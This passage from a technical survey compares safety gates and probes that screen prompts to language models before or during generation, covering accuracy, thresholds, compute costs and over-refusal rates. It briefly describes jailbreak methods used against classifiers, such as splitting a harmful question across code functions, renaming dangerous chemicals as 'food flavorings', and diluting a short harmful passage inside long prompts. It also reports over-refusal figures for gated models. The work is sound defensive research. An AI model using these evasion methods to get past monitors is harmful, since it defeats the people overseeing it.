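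The search matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang and colleagues compared the searched openings with handwritten ones. On Qwen3-8B, the handwritten set had an AUROC of 0.299, meaning it ranked harmful requests below harmless ones more often than not, while the searched set reached 0.840. On Qwen2.5-72B, which answers directly, the two sets scored 0.912 and 0.915. Some of the searched openings for the Qwen3 models, such as one that begins with "denison", are not natural replies. These openings are statistical markers that happened to separate the 60 sample prompts, and they transfer poorly between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

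### Accuracy and added time

Yang and colleagues tested eight models on five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. They also asked each model directly whether each prompt was safe to answer. The table shows four of the models, with F1 scores averaged over the five datasets and added times measured on a server with four A100 GPUs.

| Model | F1 of Prefix Probing (%) | F1 of the direct question (%) | Added time, prompt recomputed (ms) | Added time, cache reused (ms) |
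|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 82.9 | 30.3 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.6 | 85.9 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 84.9 | 203.8 | 13.9 |

On most models, the method scores close to or slightly above asking the model directly, and the model doesn't have to write a verdict. The exceptions are the two Qwen3 models, where the method scores 6 to 7 points lower than asking directly. Reusing the cache made the test 5 to 16 times faster across the eight models.

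Prefix Probing's best average, 86.1 per cent on Qwen2.5-72B, is about level with the strongest guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard, at 85.6 per cent each. It did worse than both guards on WildGuardTest, which Yang and colleagues chose for its jailbreaks. There it scored 81 to 82 per cent on the three models they compared with guards, while WildGuard scored 88.9 and Qwen3Guard-8B 89.7. A jailbreak is written to make the model more likely to agree, and the method measures agreement, so a lower score on this dataset is to be expected.

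Yang and colleagues also tested a classifier that reads the model's hidden states. It averaged 73 to 76 per cent, 4 to 11 points below Prefix Probing on the same models. This gap is weak evidence against probes in general, because the classifier was trained on three other datasets, while Prefix Probing's openings came from the training portion of one of the five test datasets. Several of the probes in the previous section scored much higher when their training and test data matched.

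Like a probe that predicts refusal, Prefix Probing can miss harmful requests that the model would answer. In a separate experiment with harmful prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the model answered about 5 per cent of them harmfully, even though it had classified those prompts as unsafe when asked directly.

### Token count and running time

Testing N openings of average length L adds about N × L tokens. For example, running 8 openings of 5 tokens each after a 4,000-token prompt adds 40 tokens, or 1 per cent of the prompt's length.

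The test tokens' share of the arithmetic is slightly above 1 per cent. Each test token attends to all 4,000 prompt tokens, whereas a prompt token attends to 2,000 on average. The 40 test tokens need about 160,000 query–key products in each attention calculation, or 2 per cent of the roughly 8 million needed for the prompt. Most of the other work in a layer is the same for every token, so the test tokens' share of it is 1 per cent.

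Running time follows neither figure closely. Like a decoding step, a pass over 40 tokens has to read all of the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for 40 tokens. Starting a separate pass also adds a fixed amount of time. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of opening pairs on Qwen2.5-72B from one to five, the added time grew by a factor of about 2.6, from 5.4 to 13.9 ms. Their measurements fit a fixed 3.3 ms or so plus roughly 2.1 ms for each pair. AUROC rose from 0.877 with one pair to 0.915 with five. Three pairs reached 0.909, so an operator who needs a faster check could drop two pairs with little loss in AUROC.

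The test tokens add proportionally more to prefill if part of the prompt is already cached from an earlier request. If 3,600 of the 4,000 tokens are cached, prefill processes only the remaining 400, and the 40 test tokens add 10 per cent to that.

Memory can be a larger problem than time, because each of the eight openings is a separate continuation of the prompt and may need its own copy of the cache. Serving software such as vLLM can let all eight share one copy, but simpler software may not. When Rajput ran two continuations of one prompt with a standard research library, the library copied the prompt's cache for each one. With Llama-3.1-8B and a 4,000-token prompt, eight copies would take about 4 GB.

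### IntroLM and its trained test token

*IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether the model will answer a request correctly. It places a special token, [CPX], after the prompt and applies a linear classifier to that token's hidden state. The model processes [CPX] in the same parallel pass as the prompt, so this method avoids the fixed overhead of a second pass.

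An untrained token would gather little useful information, so IntroLM uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains relatively few weights, to change how the model processes [CPX]. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while an update of rank 32 (the width of B and the height of A) has only about 262,000.

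An ordinary LoRA update applies to every token. IntroLM's version, token-conditional LoRA, applies only to [CPX]. If H holds one hidden state per row, each adapted projection computes

HW + (HΔW) ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the mask M is 1 in the [CPX] rows and 0 in all others.

For example, suppose a prompt token has the hidden state (1, 2), [CPX] has (3, 1), and W leaves both unchanged. If both rows of ΔW are (0, 0.5), then HΔW is (0, 1.5) for the prompt token and (0, 2) for [CPX]. The mask removes the first update and keeps the second, so the prompt token stays at (1, 2) and [CPX] becomes (3, 3). Ordinary LoRA would have changed the prompt token to (1, 3.5).

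In the main experiments, Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues adapted five of the seven projections in each layer, leaving the key and value projections unchanged. Adapting the query projection lets [CPX] learn which parts of the prompt to attend to. The system also keeps [CPX] out of the KV cache and starts decoding from the last prompt token, so the answer is the same as the unmodified model's.

### How much the extra token adds

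To obtain training labels, Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer every question and used a second model to check its answers against reference answers. They built two main datasets. General QA combines about 137,000 questions on general knowledge, academic subjects and school mathematics, with prompts of about 300 tokens. HotpotQA has about 97,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages, with prompts of about 1,500 tokens. Qwen3-8B answered 21 per cent of the General QA questions and 14 per cent of the HotpotQA questions wrongly.

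The IntroLM paper compares IntroLM with DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate text classifier with 435 million parameters, and with a linear classifier on the last prompt token's hidden state, which is in effect a final-token probe. The table gives AUROC.

| Predictor | General QA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Final-token classifier on Qwen3-8B | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| IntroLM on Qwen3-8B | 0.891 | 0.863 |

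IntroLM beats DeBERTa by 0.133 on General QA. The final-token classifier, which uses no test token, accounts for 0.113 of that gain, or 85 per cent. On HotpotQA, it accounts for 0.092 of 0.145, or 63 per cent. Most of the gain therefore comes simply from using the model's hidden states. [CPX] and its adapter add a little on short questions and more on long ones.

The extra token doesn't help without the adapter. When Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues trained only the [CPX] embedding and the classifier on General QA, AUROC was 0.857, slightly below the final-token classifier. So the improvement comes from changing how the model processes the extra token. Adapting only the feed-forward projections, which process each token separately, was enough to reach 0.891.

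Part of IntroLM's lead over DeBERTa on HotpotQA comes from reading more of the prompt. BERT-style classifiers like DeBERTa usually read only 512 tokens, about a third of an average HotpotQA prompt. A version of IntroLM limited to the first 512 tokens scored 0.778, losing more than half of that lead. The rest may come as much from Qwen3-8B's size as from its being the model that would answer the prompt.

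Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues also trained IntroLM on Qwen3-8B to predict the errors of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 0.838, nearly the same as the 0.842 Qwen3-1.7B scored when predicting its own errors. This also suggests that, although the method is called "introspective", much of its score reflects how hard a question is, which another capable model can estimate too.

The score is also available before prefill ends. When [CPX] and the classifier used only the first 24 of the 36 layers, AUROC on General QA was 0.879. A system that rerouted a request at that point could skip the last third of the layers. With only the first 18 layers, AUROC fell to 0.813.

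All of these figures come from test questions drawn from the same datasets as the training questions, so they don't show how far accuracy would drop on unfamiliar subjects and formats.

### Routing with IntroLM

Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues then used the score to choose between two models. Qwen3-8B first processes the prompt. If its predicted chance of success reaches a threshold, it answers using the cached prompt. Otherwise, Qwen3-32B processes the prompt from the beginning and answers. They varied the thresholds to compare this router, at equal reliability, with one that uses a BERT-style classifier to choose before either model runs.

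| Reduction against the BERT-style router | General QA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the larger model, average | 30% | 41% |
| Calls to the larger model, maximum | 50% | 49% |
| Response time, average | 15% | 18% |
| Response time, maximum | 34% | 30% |

The averages are more reliable than the maxima, which depend on choosing the most favourable threshold. Response time falls less than the number of calls because Qwen3-8B must complete prefill even for requests it passes on.

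Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues calculated the average response times rather than measuring them on a working router. They measured the speed of each model on two H100 GPUs, then used a formula that combines TTFT, TPOT and the share of requests sent to each model. The formula has no term for queues or for requests competing for the same GPU, both of which could change the result on a busy server.

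The reliability figures count only the smaller model's wrong answers and treat every answer from the larger model as correct. Suppose a router keeps 700 of 1,000 questions on the smaller model, which gets 70 wrong, and sends the other 300 to the larger model, which gets 60 wrong. Reliability by this definition is 93 per cent, but the true accuracy is 87 per cent. Errors by the larger model are likely to be common, because it receives the questions the router considers hardest. Ignoring them inflates the reliability of both routers, so it probably distorts the absolute figures more than the comparison.

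### Adapters that can use the base model's cache

A set of LoRA updates trained for one task is called an adapter, and a server can load many adapters for one base model. An operator might want one adapter that detects jailbreaks and another that checks whether the supplied documents contain an answer. With ordinary adapters, the server would have to reprocess the whole prompt for each check.

In the first layer, the base model computes the keys as K = XW, where X holds the layer's inputs. An ordinary adapter computes K = X(W + ΔW) for every prompt token, so its keys differ from the cached ones, as in the earlier example, where (1, 2) became (1, 3.5). The changed attention then alters the inputs to the next layer, so the keys and values in later layers would differ even if the adapter left those layers' weights unchanged.

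*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras et al., 2025) solves this by switching the adapter on only after the prompt. The method appends a short invocation sequence, usually three or four tokens that include a word for the task. Queries, keys and values come from W until this sequence starts, and from W + ΔW after that.

The caches match at every layer, by induction. In the first layer, the prompt tokens have the same inputs and weights in both models, so their outputs are the same. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, where the weights also match, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. With 4,000 cached tokens and a four-token invocation, each attention calculation needs about 16,000 query–key products for the new tokens, compared with about 8 million for an ordinary adapter, which starts again from the first token.

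Activated LoRA leaves the prompt tokens untouched, as token-conditional LoRA does, but unlike the latter it can also adapt the keys and values of its own tokens. It also outputs its verdict as text, such as "Y" or "N" for the jailbreak detector. As with other test tokens, the system must discard the adapter's cache entries before the base model answers.

An activated adapter has to find the information it needs in a cache computed by the base model, whereas an ordinary adapter can modify the prompt's keys and values to mark that information for later use. Greenewald and colleagues found that an activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank to perform as well as an ordinary one.

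For jailbreak detection, they trained both kinds of adapter on Granite 3.2 8B and tested them on 3,282 prompts from datasets absent from training. The activated adapter caught 86.3 per cent of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of the harmless prompts. The ordinary adapter caught 89.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 400 positive, the activated adapter would flag about 345 requests correctly and 125 wrongly, a precision of 73 per cent. Real traffic may produce more false flags, because the harmless test prompts came from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, few of which look like attacks.

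A second adapter decides whether a question can be answered from the supplied documents, so that the system can reply "I don't know" without generating an answer. The activated adapter's F1 was 82.2 per cent on questions about single passages, compared with 77.4 for the ordinary adapter. On longer conversations the two were practically equal, at 86.2 and 86.1.

### Running an ordinary adapter on the wrong cache

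An operator who already has an ordinary adapter could still try running it on the base model's cache. Rajput tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with two adapters, one for school mathematics and one for questions about supplied documents. Each adapter processed only the last prompt token and then wrote the answer.

With 8,000-token prompts, TTFT fell from 486 to 30 ms, not counting the time the base model had taken to fill the cache. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 54.4 to 49.8 per cent, a loss of 4.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 8.8). A second adapter, trained from a different random starting point, lost only 0.8 points, which could be chance. On the document questions, F1 fell by 6.6 points with 2,000-token prompts and by 4.5 with 8,000-token ones. Reusing the cache this way may be tolerable for some tasks, but a developer would have to measure the loss for each adapter.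 Rajput tested the effect on written answers but not on gate scores.

*LRAgent* (2026) reduces the mismatch by keeping each adapter's contribution to the values in a separate, compressed cache. The adapters share the base model's part of the values and all of the keys. The result is still approximate because the layer inputs differ slightly between adapters.

### Serving the check and the answer together

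Serving software has to detect when two models can share a cache. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and labels each one with a hash of its tokens and all the blocks before it. For an ordinary adapter, the hash also includes the adapter's identifier, which keeps its blocks separate from the base model's. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) removes the identifier from blocks that precede the invocation sequence, so the two models can share them. vLLM shares only full blocks, so the adapted model may have to recompute a few tokens at the end of the prompt.

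An activated adapter and the base model can each reuse the other's cache. This is useful for a gate because the adapter can process a new prompt and return its verdict, and the base model can then answer from the cache the adapter filled. Li and colleagues found similar speedups in this order and in the reverse, where the adapter checks a finished answer. In the reverse order, with prompts of about 65,000 tokens, the activated adapter's TTFT was over 100 times shorter than that of an ordinary adapter, which recomputes the prompt, and its total time for a 16-token verdict was up to 58 times shorter. Even an activated adapter takes longer than running no check.

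The savings also depend on the cache staying intact until the next model uses it. When Li and colleagues sent long requests at a high rate, the cache filled up and vLLM overwrote blocks that later steps would have reused. The model then had to process those parts of the prompt again, which reduced the speedup.

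## Refusing a request before generation

As the earlier example of 10,000 requests showed, many of the requests a gate flags may be acceptable. The threshold determines how many acceptable requests the gate flags, and what happens to the users who sent them depends on how the system responds to a flag.

### Precision when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A gate with a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent refuses 950 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Only 8.7 per cent of the 10,940 refused requests are harmful.

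| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Acceptable requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

The table keeps the true-positive rate at 95 per cent, so each row requires a better probe than the last. Raising the threshold of an existing probe lowers both the true-positive and false-positive rates. If this cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and the true-positive rate to 70 per cent, the gate would miss 300 harmful requests instead of 50, and precision would be 41 per cent.

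The ratio of harmful to acceptable requests among those flagged is

(harmful requests / acceptable requests in the traffic) × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

In the first row, this ratio is (1,000 / 999,000) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 0.095, so the gate refuses about one harmful request for every ten or eleven acceptable ones. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, a gate with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would again have a precision of 8.7 per cent.

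### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Operators can set the threshold from the scores of ordinary requests. For example, to flag 0.1 per cent of 100,000 logged requests, an operator would set the threshold at the 100th highest score. A count of 100 varies by about 20 either way by chance, so the true flag rate is probably between 0.08 and 0.12 per cent. With only 1,000 logged requests, the threshold would depend on a single score.

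This procedure fixes the share of all requests that the gate flags, which differs from the false-positive rate because the logs contain some harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the difference is small at a flag rate of 1 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent a good gate would flag mostly harmful requests. Reviewing a sample of flagged requests by hand shows how many are mistakes.

Missed harmful requests are much harder to find. In the first row of the table, the gate passes 989,060 requests, of which 50 are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 passed requests to find a harmful one. Developers therefore usually estimate the true-positive rate from collections of known attacks, which may differ from the attacks a service receives.

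A threshold set on a public dataset can also produce a different refusal rate on live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe several generations of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models. They set the thresholds of two of these systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but in production the systems refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of requests. A different mix of requests could have pushed the rate above 0.1 per cent instead.

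Another way to set a threshold is to put a price on each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for Google DeepMind's probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false positives on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. On their validation data, the threshold minimises

(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

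The method counts one percentage point of false positives as much as ten points of missed attacks. Suppose one threshold flags 0.2 per cent of ordinary requests and misses 15 per cent of attacks, while a lower one flags 1 per cent and misses 8 per cent. Their weighted errors are 1.55 and 1.64 per cent, so the method selects the first threshold, even though that threshold misses almost twice as many attacks.

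When Kramár and colleagues calculated the error on their test data, they gave a weight of only 2 to false positives on "hard negatives", which are acceptable security questions that resemble attacks. They consider occasional mistakes on these questions tolerable. The people who ask them are often security professionals and students, so a service built for those users would need different weights.

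### What to do with a flagged request

A gate can respond to a flagged request in at least four ways. Suppose it mistakenly flags a pharmacist's question about what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver.

| Action | Extra work for the system | What the pharmacist receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | Almost none; the system discards the cache | A standard message, with no answer and usually no reason |
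| Refusal written by the model | Decoding of a few sentences | No answer, but an explanation that may help with rephrasing |
| Answer from a more cautious model | A full answer, and often a second prefill | Usually an answer, perhaps with less detail; sometimes a refusal |
| Slower second check | One more classification | The normal answer after a delay, if the second check clears the request |

A fixed refusal saves the most computation and does the most harm when it is wrong. At the response times Anwar and Keshvadi measured, a written refusal of 80 tokens would take about nine seconds, compared with half a second for a fixed one. Of the four actions, only a second check can completely correct the gate's mistake, and it needs to run only on flagged requests.

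Operators can combine these actions. A service could refuse the highest-scoring requests outright and send borderline ones to a second check, for example.

### SafeSwitch

*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, which makes a model write a refusal with reasons, but only when it predicts that the model would otherwise comply with a harmful request. Two small neural networks make this prediction from the model's hidden states. One estimates the probability that the instruction is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch intervenes if the product of the two probabilities exceeds 0.5.

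Three invented requests show how the product works:

| Request | Probability of harm | Probability of compliance | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model likely to refuse | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | None; the model should refuse unaided |
| Harmful, model likely to comply | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Switch to refusal |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | None; the model answers |

The product is the probability of harmful compliance only if the second network estimates how likely the model is to comply when the request is harmful. The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. A request with a 0.95 probability of harm and a 0.5 probability of compliance scores 0.475, so SafeSwitch would let it through. Han and colleagues note that operators can change the threshold.

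To train the two networks, they started with SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests in 45 categories. GPT-4 rewrote each request as a harmless one with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for cleaning products that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a friend's party. Pairing the requests this way prevents the networks from relying on sentence structure to detect harm. Questions from a reading-comprehension dataset brought the total to 11,000 instructions, and they set aside a fifth of these for evaluation.

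#### Changing the output matrix

SafeSwitch produces the refusal by changing only the model's output matrix T, to which it adds a trained matrix T_R. The raw token scores become (T + T_R)h instead of Th, where h is the final hidden state. Han and colleagues call T_R the refusal head and trained it on refusals with explanations that GPT-4 wrote. Training changes only about 6 per cent of the model's parameters.

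For example, suppose the original matrix gives "Sure" a score of 2 and "I", the first word of a refusal, a score of 1. If these were the only candidates, the probability of the refusal would be 27 per cent. If T_R subtracts 1 from the first score and adds 2 to the second, the scores become 1 and 3, and the probability of the refusal rises to 88 per cent.

The system can switch to T + T_R without another prefill because the output matrix comes after the last layer, and the layers that produce the cached keys and values do not change. It can keep using the same cache throughout the refusal, since each new token also passes through those unchanged layers.

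#### Results

Han and colleagues compared four ways of running each model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other three. The over-refusal test contains safe requests that look harmful, AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows open-ended instructions, and TriviaQA measures general knowledge.

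| Method | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM | Over-refusal test | AlpacaEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 19.2 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 68.1 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Safety instruction on every request | 49.4 | 10.4 | 63.5 | 29.9 | 67.7 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6 | 7.6 | 62.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 |

SafeSwitch prevented most of the harmful answers and barely affected general knowledge, but it made the model refuse more safe requests, lowering its score on the over-refusal test by 11 points. Across the four main models, this drop ranged from 9 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 23.5 for Ministral-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety instruction caused nearly as much over-refusal as SafeSwitch but prevented far fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench.

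SafeSwitch needs its gate to limit over-refusal. With the refusal head always on, Ministral-8B scored 2 on the over-refusal test (higher is better), compared with 55.5 with SafeSwitch and 79 for the original model. *Detecting What Queries Seek*, by Luo, Wei and Zhao, likewise reports that methods that alter a model's hidden states on every request often cause the model to refuse harmless ones.

Refusals also became more informative. The share that GPT-4 judged to give a detailed reason rose from 33 to 70 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33 to 80 per cent in Yi-1.5-9B. It was already about 95 per cent in the other two models. A wrongly flagged user would at least be more likely to learn why the request was refused.

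The safety figures probably overstate how well SafeSwitch would work on new kinds of request, because it was also trained on SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. When Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on TrustLLM alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.6 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests, instead of 6.6 per cent. That is still half the original rate. However, the two detection networks had been trained on SORRY-Bench, so the dataset was not entirely new to SafeSwitch even in this test.

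The main results also depend on the model decoding three tokens before the compliance network makes its prediction. At that point, the combined prediction reached an F1 of over 90 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Networks on the last few layers scored above 85 per cent using only the prompt. A server could hold back the three tokens so that the user never saw them, but that would slightly delay every answer. A gate that acted straight after prefill would avoid the delay but perform somewhat worse on all the benchmarks.

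SafeSwitch mistakenly flagged some harmless requests, including questions about discrimination under the Jim Crow laws, bombing an enemy base in a video game and killing a mosquito. All three contain words common in harmful requests, and the first network misclassified each request as harmful.

### A detector with a more cautious model

SafeSwitch changes how the same model writes its reply. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but...* (2025) instead proposes sending flagged requests to a separate model trained for safety, while the ordinary model answers the rest. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues published a later version of this work in 2026 as *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*.

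An invented example shows what the two steps can achieve. Suppose the ordinary model answers 40 per cent of harmful requests, the cautious model answers 5 per cent, and the detector catches 90 per cent. The whole system then answers

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.5%

of harmful requests. The calculation assumes that the ordinary model is no more likely to comply with the requests that the detector misses. If a disguise fools both, the ordinary model might answer 80 per cent of the missed requests, and the total would rise to 12.5 per cent. Most of the remaining harm would then come from the detector's misses, and a more cautious second model could not prevent it.

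The effect on wrongly flagged users depends on how often the cautious model refuses. In the first base-rate example, 9,990 acceptable requests were flagged. If the cautious model refused 30 per cent of them, about 3,000 users would be refused and the other 7,000 would get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

If the cautious model were an Activated LoRA adapter on the ordinary model, it would not need a second prefill.

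In the 2026 version, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the detector, which compares the last prompt token's hidden state in several layers with the averages for safe and harmful prompts. They combined it with a fixed refusal and with two ways of making the same model more cautious: a safety instruction in the prompt, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states during generation to push it towards safe answers. They applied each of these two methods to every request and then only to flagged ones. The table shows the results on the test portion of WildGuardMix, in per cent.

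| Method | Llama-3 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3 8B: acceptable requests refused | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 2.5 | 78.3 | 1.9 |
| Fixed refusal if flagged | 15.5 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 6.2 |
| Safety instruction on every request | 25.1 | 6.0 | 54.1 | 3.5 |
| Safety instruction if flagged | 26.9 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 2.4 |
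| Steering on every request | 35.9 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 18.7 |
| Steering if flagged | 44.6 | 4.7 | 45.9 | 3.6 |

Applying an intervention only to flagged requests consistently reduced wrongful refusals, most clearly for steering on Llama, where they fell from 53.8 to 4.7 per cent. It also somewhat increased the number of harmful answers. Steering is a poor way to handle flagged requests on Llama, which answered more of the harmful requests with gated steering than with no intervention.

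The fixed refusal prevented the largest number of harmful answers in both models. It also increased the refusal rate for acceptable requests by 3 to 4 percentage points, more than the other gated methods did. The choice is therefore between preventing more harmful answers and answering more of the users whose requests were wrongly flagged. Placing a safety instruction before the user's request also requires a second prefill.

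These figures slightly overstate the detector's performance, since it learned from the training portion of the same dataset. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that it flags about 1 per cent of benign prompts. In the first base-rate example, that false-positive rate meant that nine in ten flags were mistakes. A detector with this rate would need to trigger a milder action than refusal, or be followed by a second check.

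### How two-stage checking works

In two-stage checking, a probe that uses little compute scores every request and passes suspicious ones to a stronger, slower classifier. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage adds computation and a short delay rather than causing a refusal.

Suppose the gate in the first example passes its 10,940 flagged requests to a second classifier, which keeps 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the acceptable ones. About 903 harmful and 100 acceptable requests remain. Precision rises from 8.7 to 90 per cent, while the true-positive rate of the two stages together falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

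The gain is smaller if both stages make the same mistakes, so a second stage helps most when it bases its decision on different evidence from the first. Acceptable requests that reach the second classifier already look suspicious, so it will probably flag more of them than its usual false-positive rate suggests. If it flagged 20 per cent of them, 1,998 acceptable requests would remain and precision would be only 31 per cent.

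If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

Both c₁ and q therefore have to be small. If the first stage is a large model, using two stages saves little even when the second seldom runs, as Anthropic found.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's classifiers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first design, which used two classifiers trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One read only the prompt, while the other checked only the answer as the model wrote it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this design added 23 per cent to computation and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic.

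Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. In one attack, the prompt scatters a harmful question across several functions in code, and the model reassembles it while answering. In another, the prompt tells the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looks harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone and then each new part of the answer together with the prompt.

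They tested four systems in turn. "Last generation" is their own version of the original pair. The two-stage cascade uses a small language model to select exchanges for a larger one. The production-grade system replaces the small model with a linear probe on the answering model's hidden states.

| System | Compute relative to last generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production requests refused |
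|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

#### Where the savings come from

The formula for average compute explains most of the last step. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10 per cent of the traffic. If the second uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that. A linear probe uses almost no compute by comparison. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a large model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes on 5.5 per cent of the traffic, so the average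 falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the cascade's.

The production-grade system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. That factor includes a threefold reduction from updating the larger classifier, which is unrelated to probes. If the last-generation system had the original design's 23 per cent overhead, the production-grade system would add a little under 1 per cent to the main model's computation.

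#### Refusals

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and recorded what it would have refused. Out of a million requests, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the second stage, which would clear all but about 500. Refusing requests on the probe's score alone, at the same threshold, would turn away about 110 times as many.

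The system refused 0.05 per cent of all requests. Nobody has reported how many of those refusals were correct, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. It is much lower than the original design's 0.38 per cent but only modestly lower than the 0.073 per cent of Anthropic's last-generation version, and the two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests.

For an exchange that reaches the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −4 give −0.15, so a confident classifier can outweigh a confident probe. Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, and the probe's and classifier's scores on attack attempts were less correlated than those of the two classifiers. This suggests that hidden states provide evidence that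 another model does not get from the text. The probe alone flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so removing the second stage would hurt researchers in the affected fields most.

#### Resistance to attack

People paid to attack the systems tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Attackers found one such vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of work. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

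The vulnerability rates are uncertain because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks respectively. For the system with one successful attack in 198,000 queries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The rewards and half of the questions also changed before the last two tests, which makes the rates harder to compare. The results are good evidence that the system that uses less compute is not much weaker than the others, but they only weakly support the claim that it is stronger.

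The results also don't show how well a gate right after prefill would perform, because they combine flags raised before and during the answer. Both the probe and the second-stage classifier keep checking the exchange while the model writes its answer. If the system flags an exchange late, the user may see the answer stop halfway.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, including earlier turns of the conversation, so their design is closer to a gate that runs after prefill.

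| System | Component | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Input classifier | Prompt only |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Output classifier | Answer only |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Probe and second-stage classifier | Prompt, then prompt and answer so far |
| Gemini probes | Probe and second-stage language model | Prompt only, with any earlier turns |

Cyberattacks are hard for a gate to detect because requests from attackers and defenders can look almost the same. Very long prompts add to the difficulty. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so thousands of harmless tokens can't dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

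They compared this probe with language models instructed to classify the same requests. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
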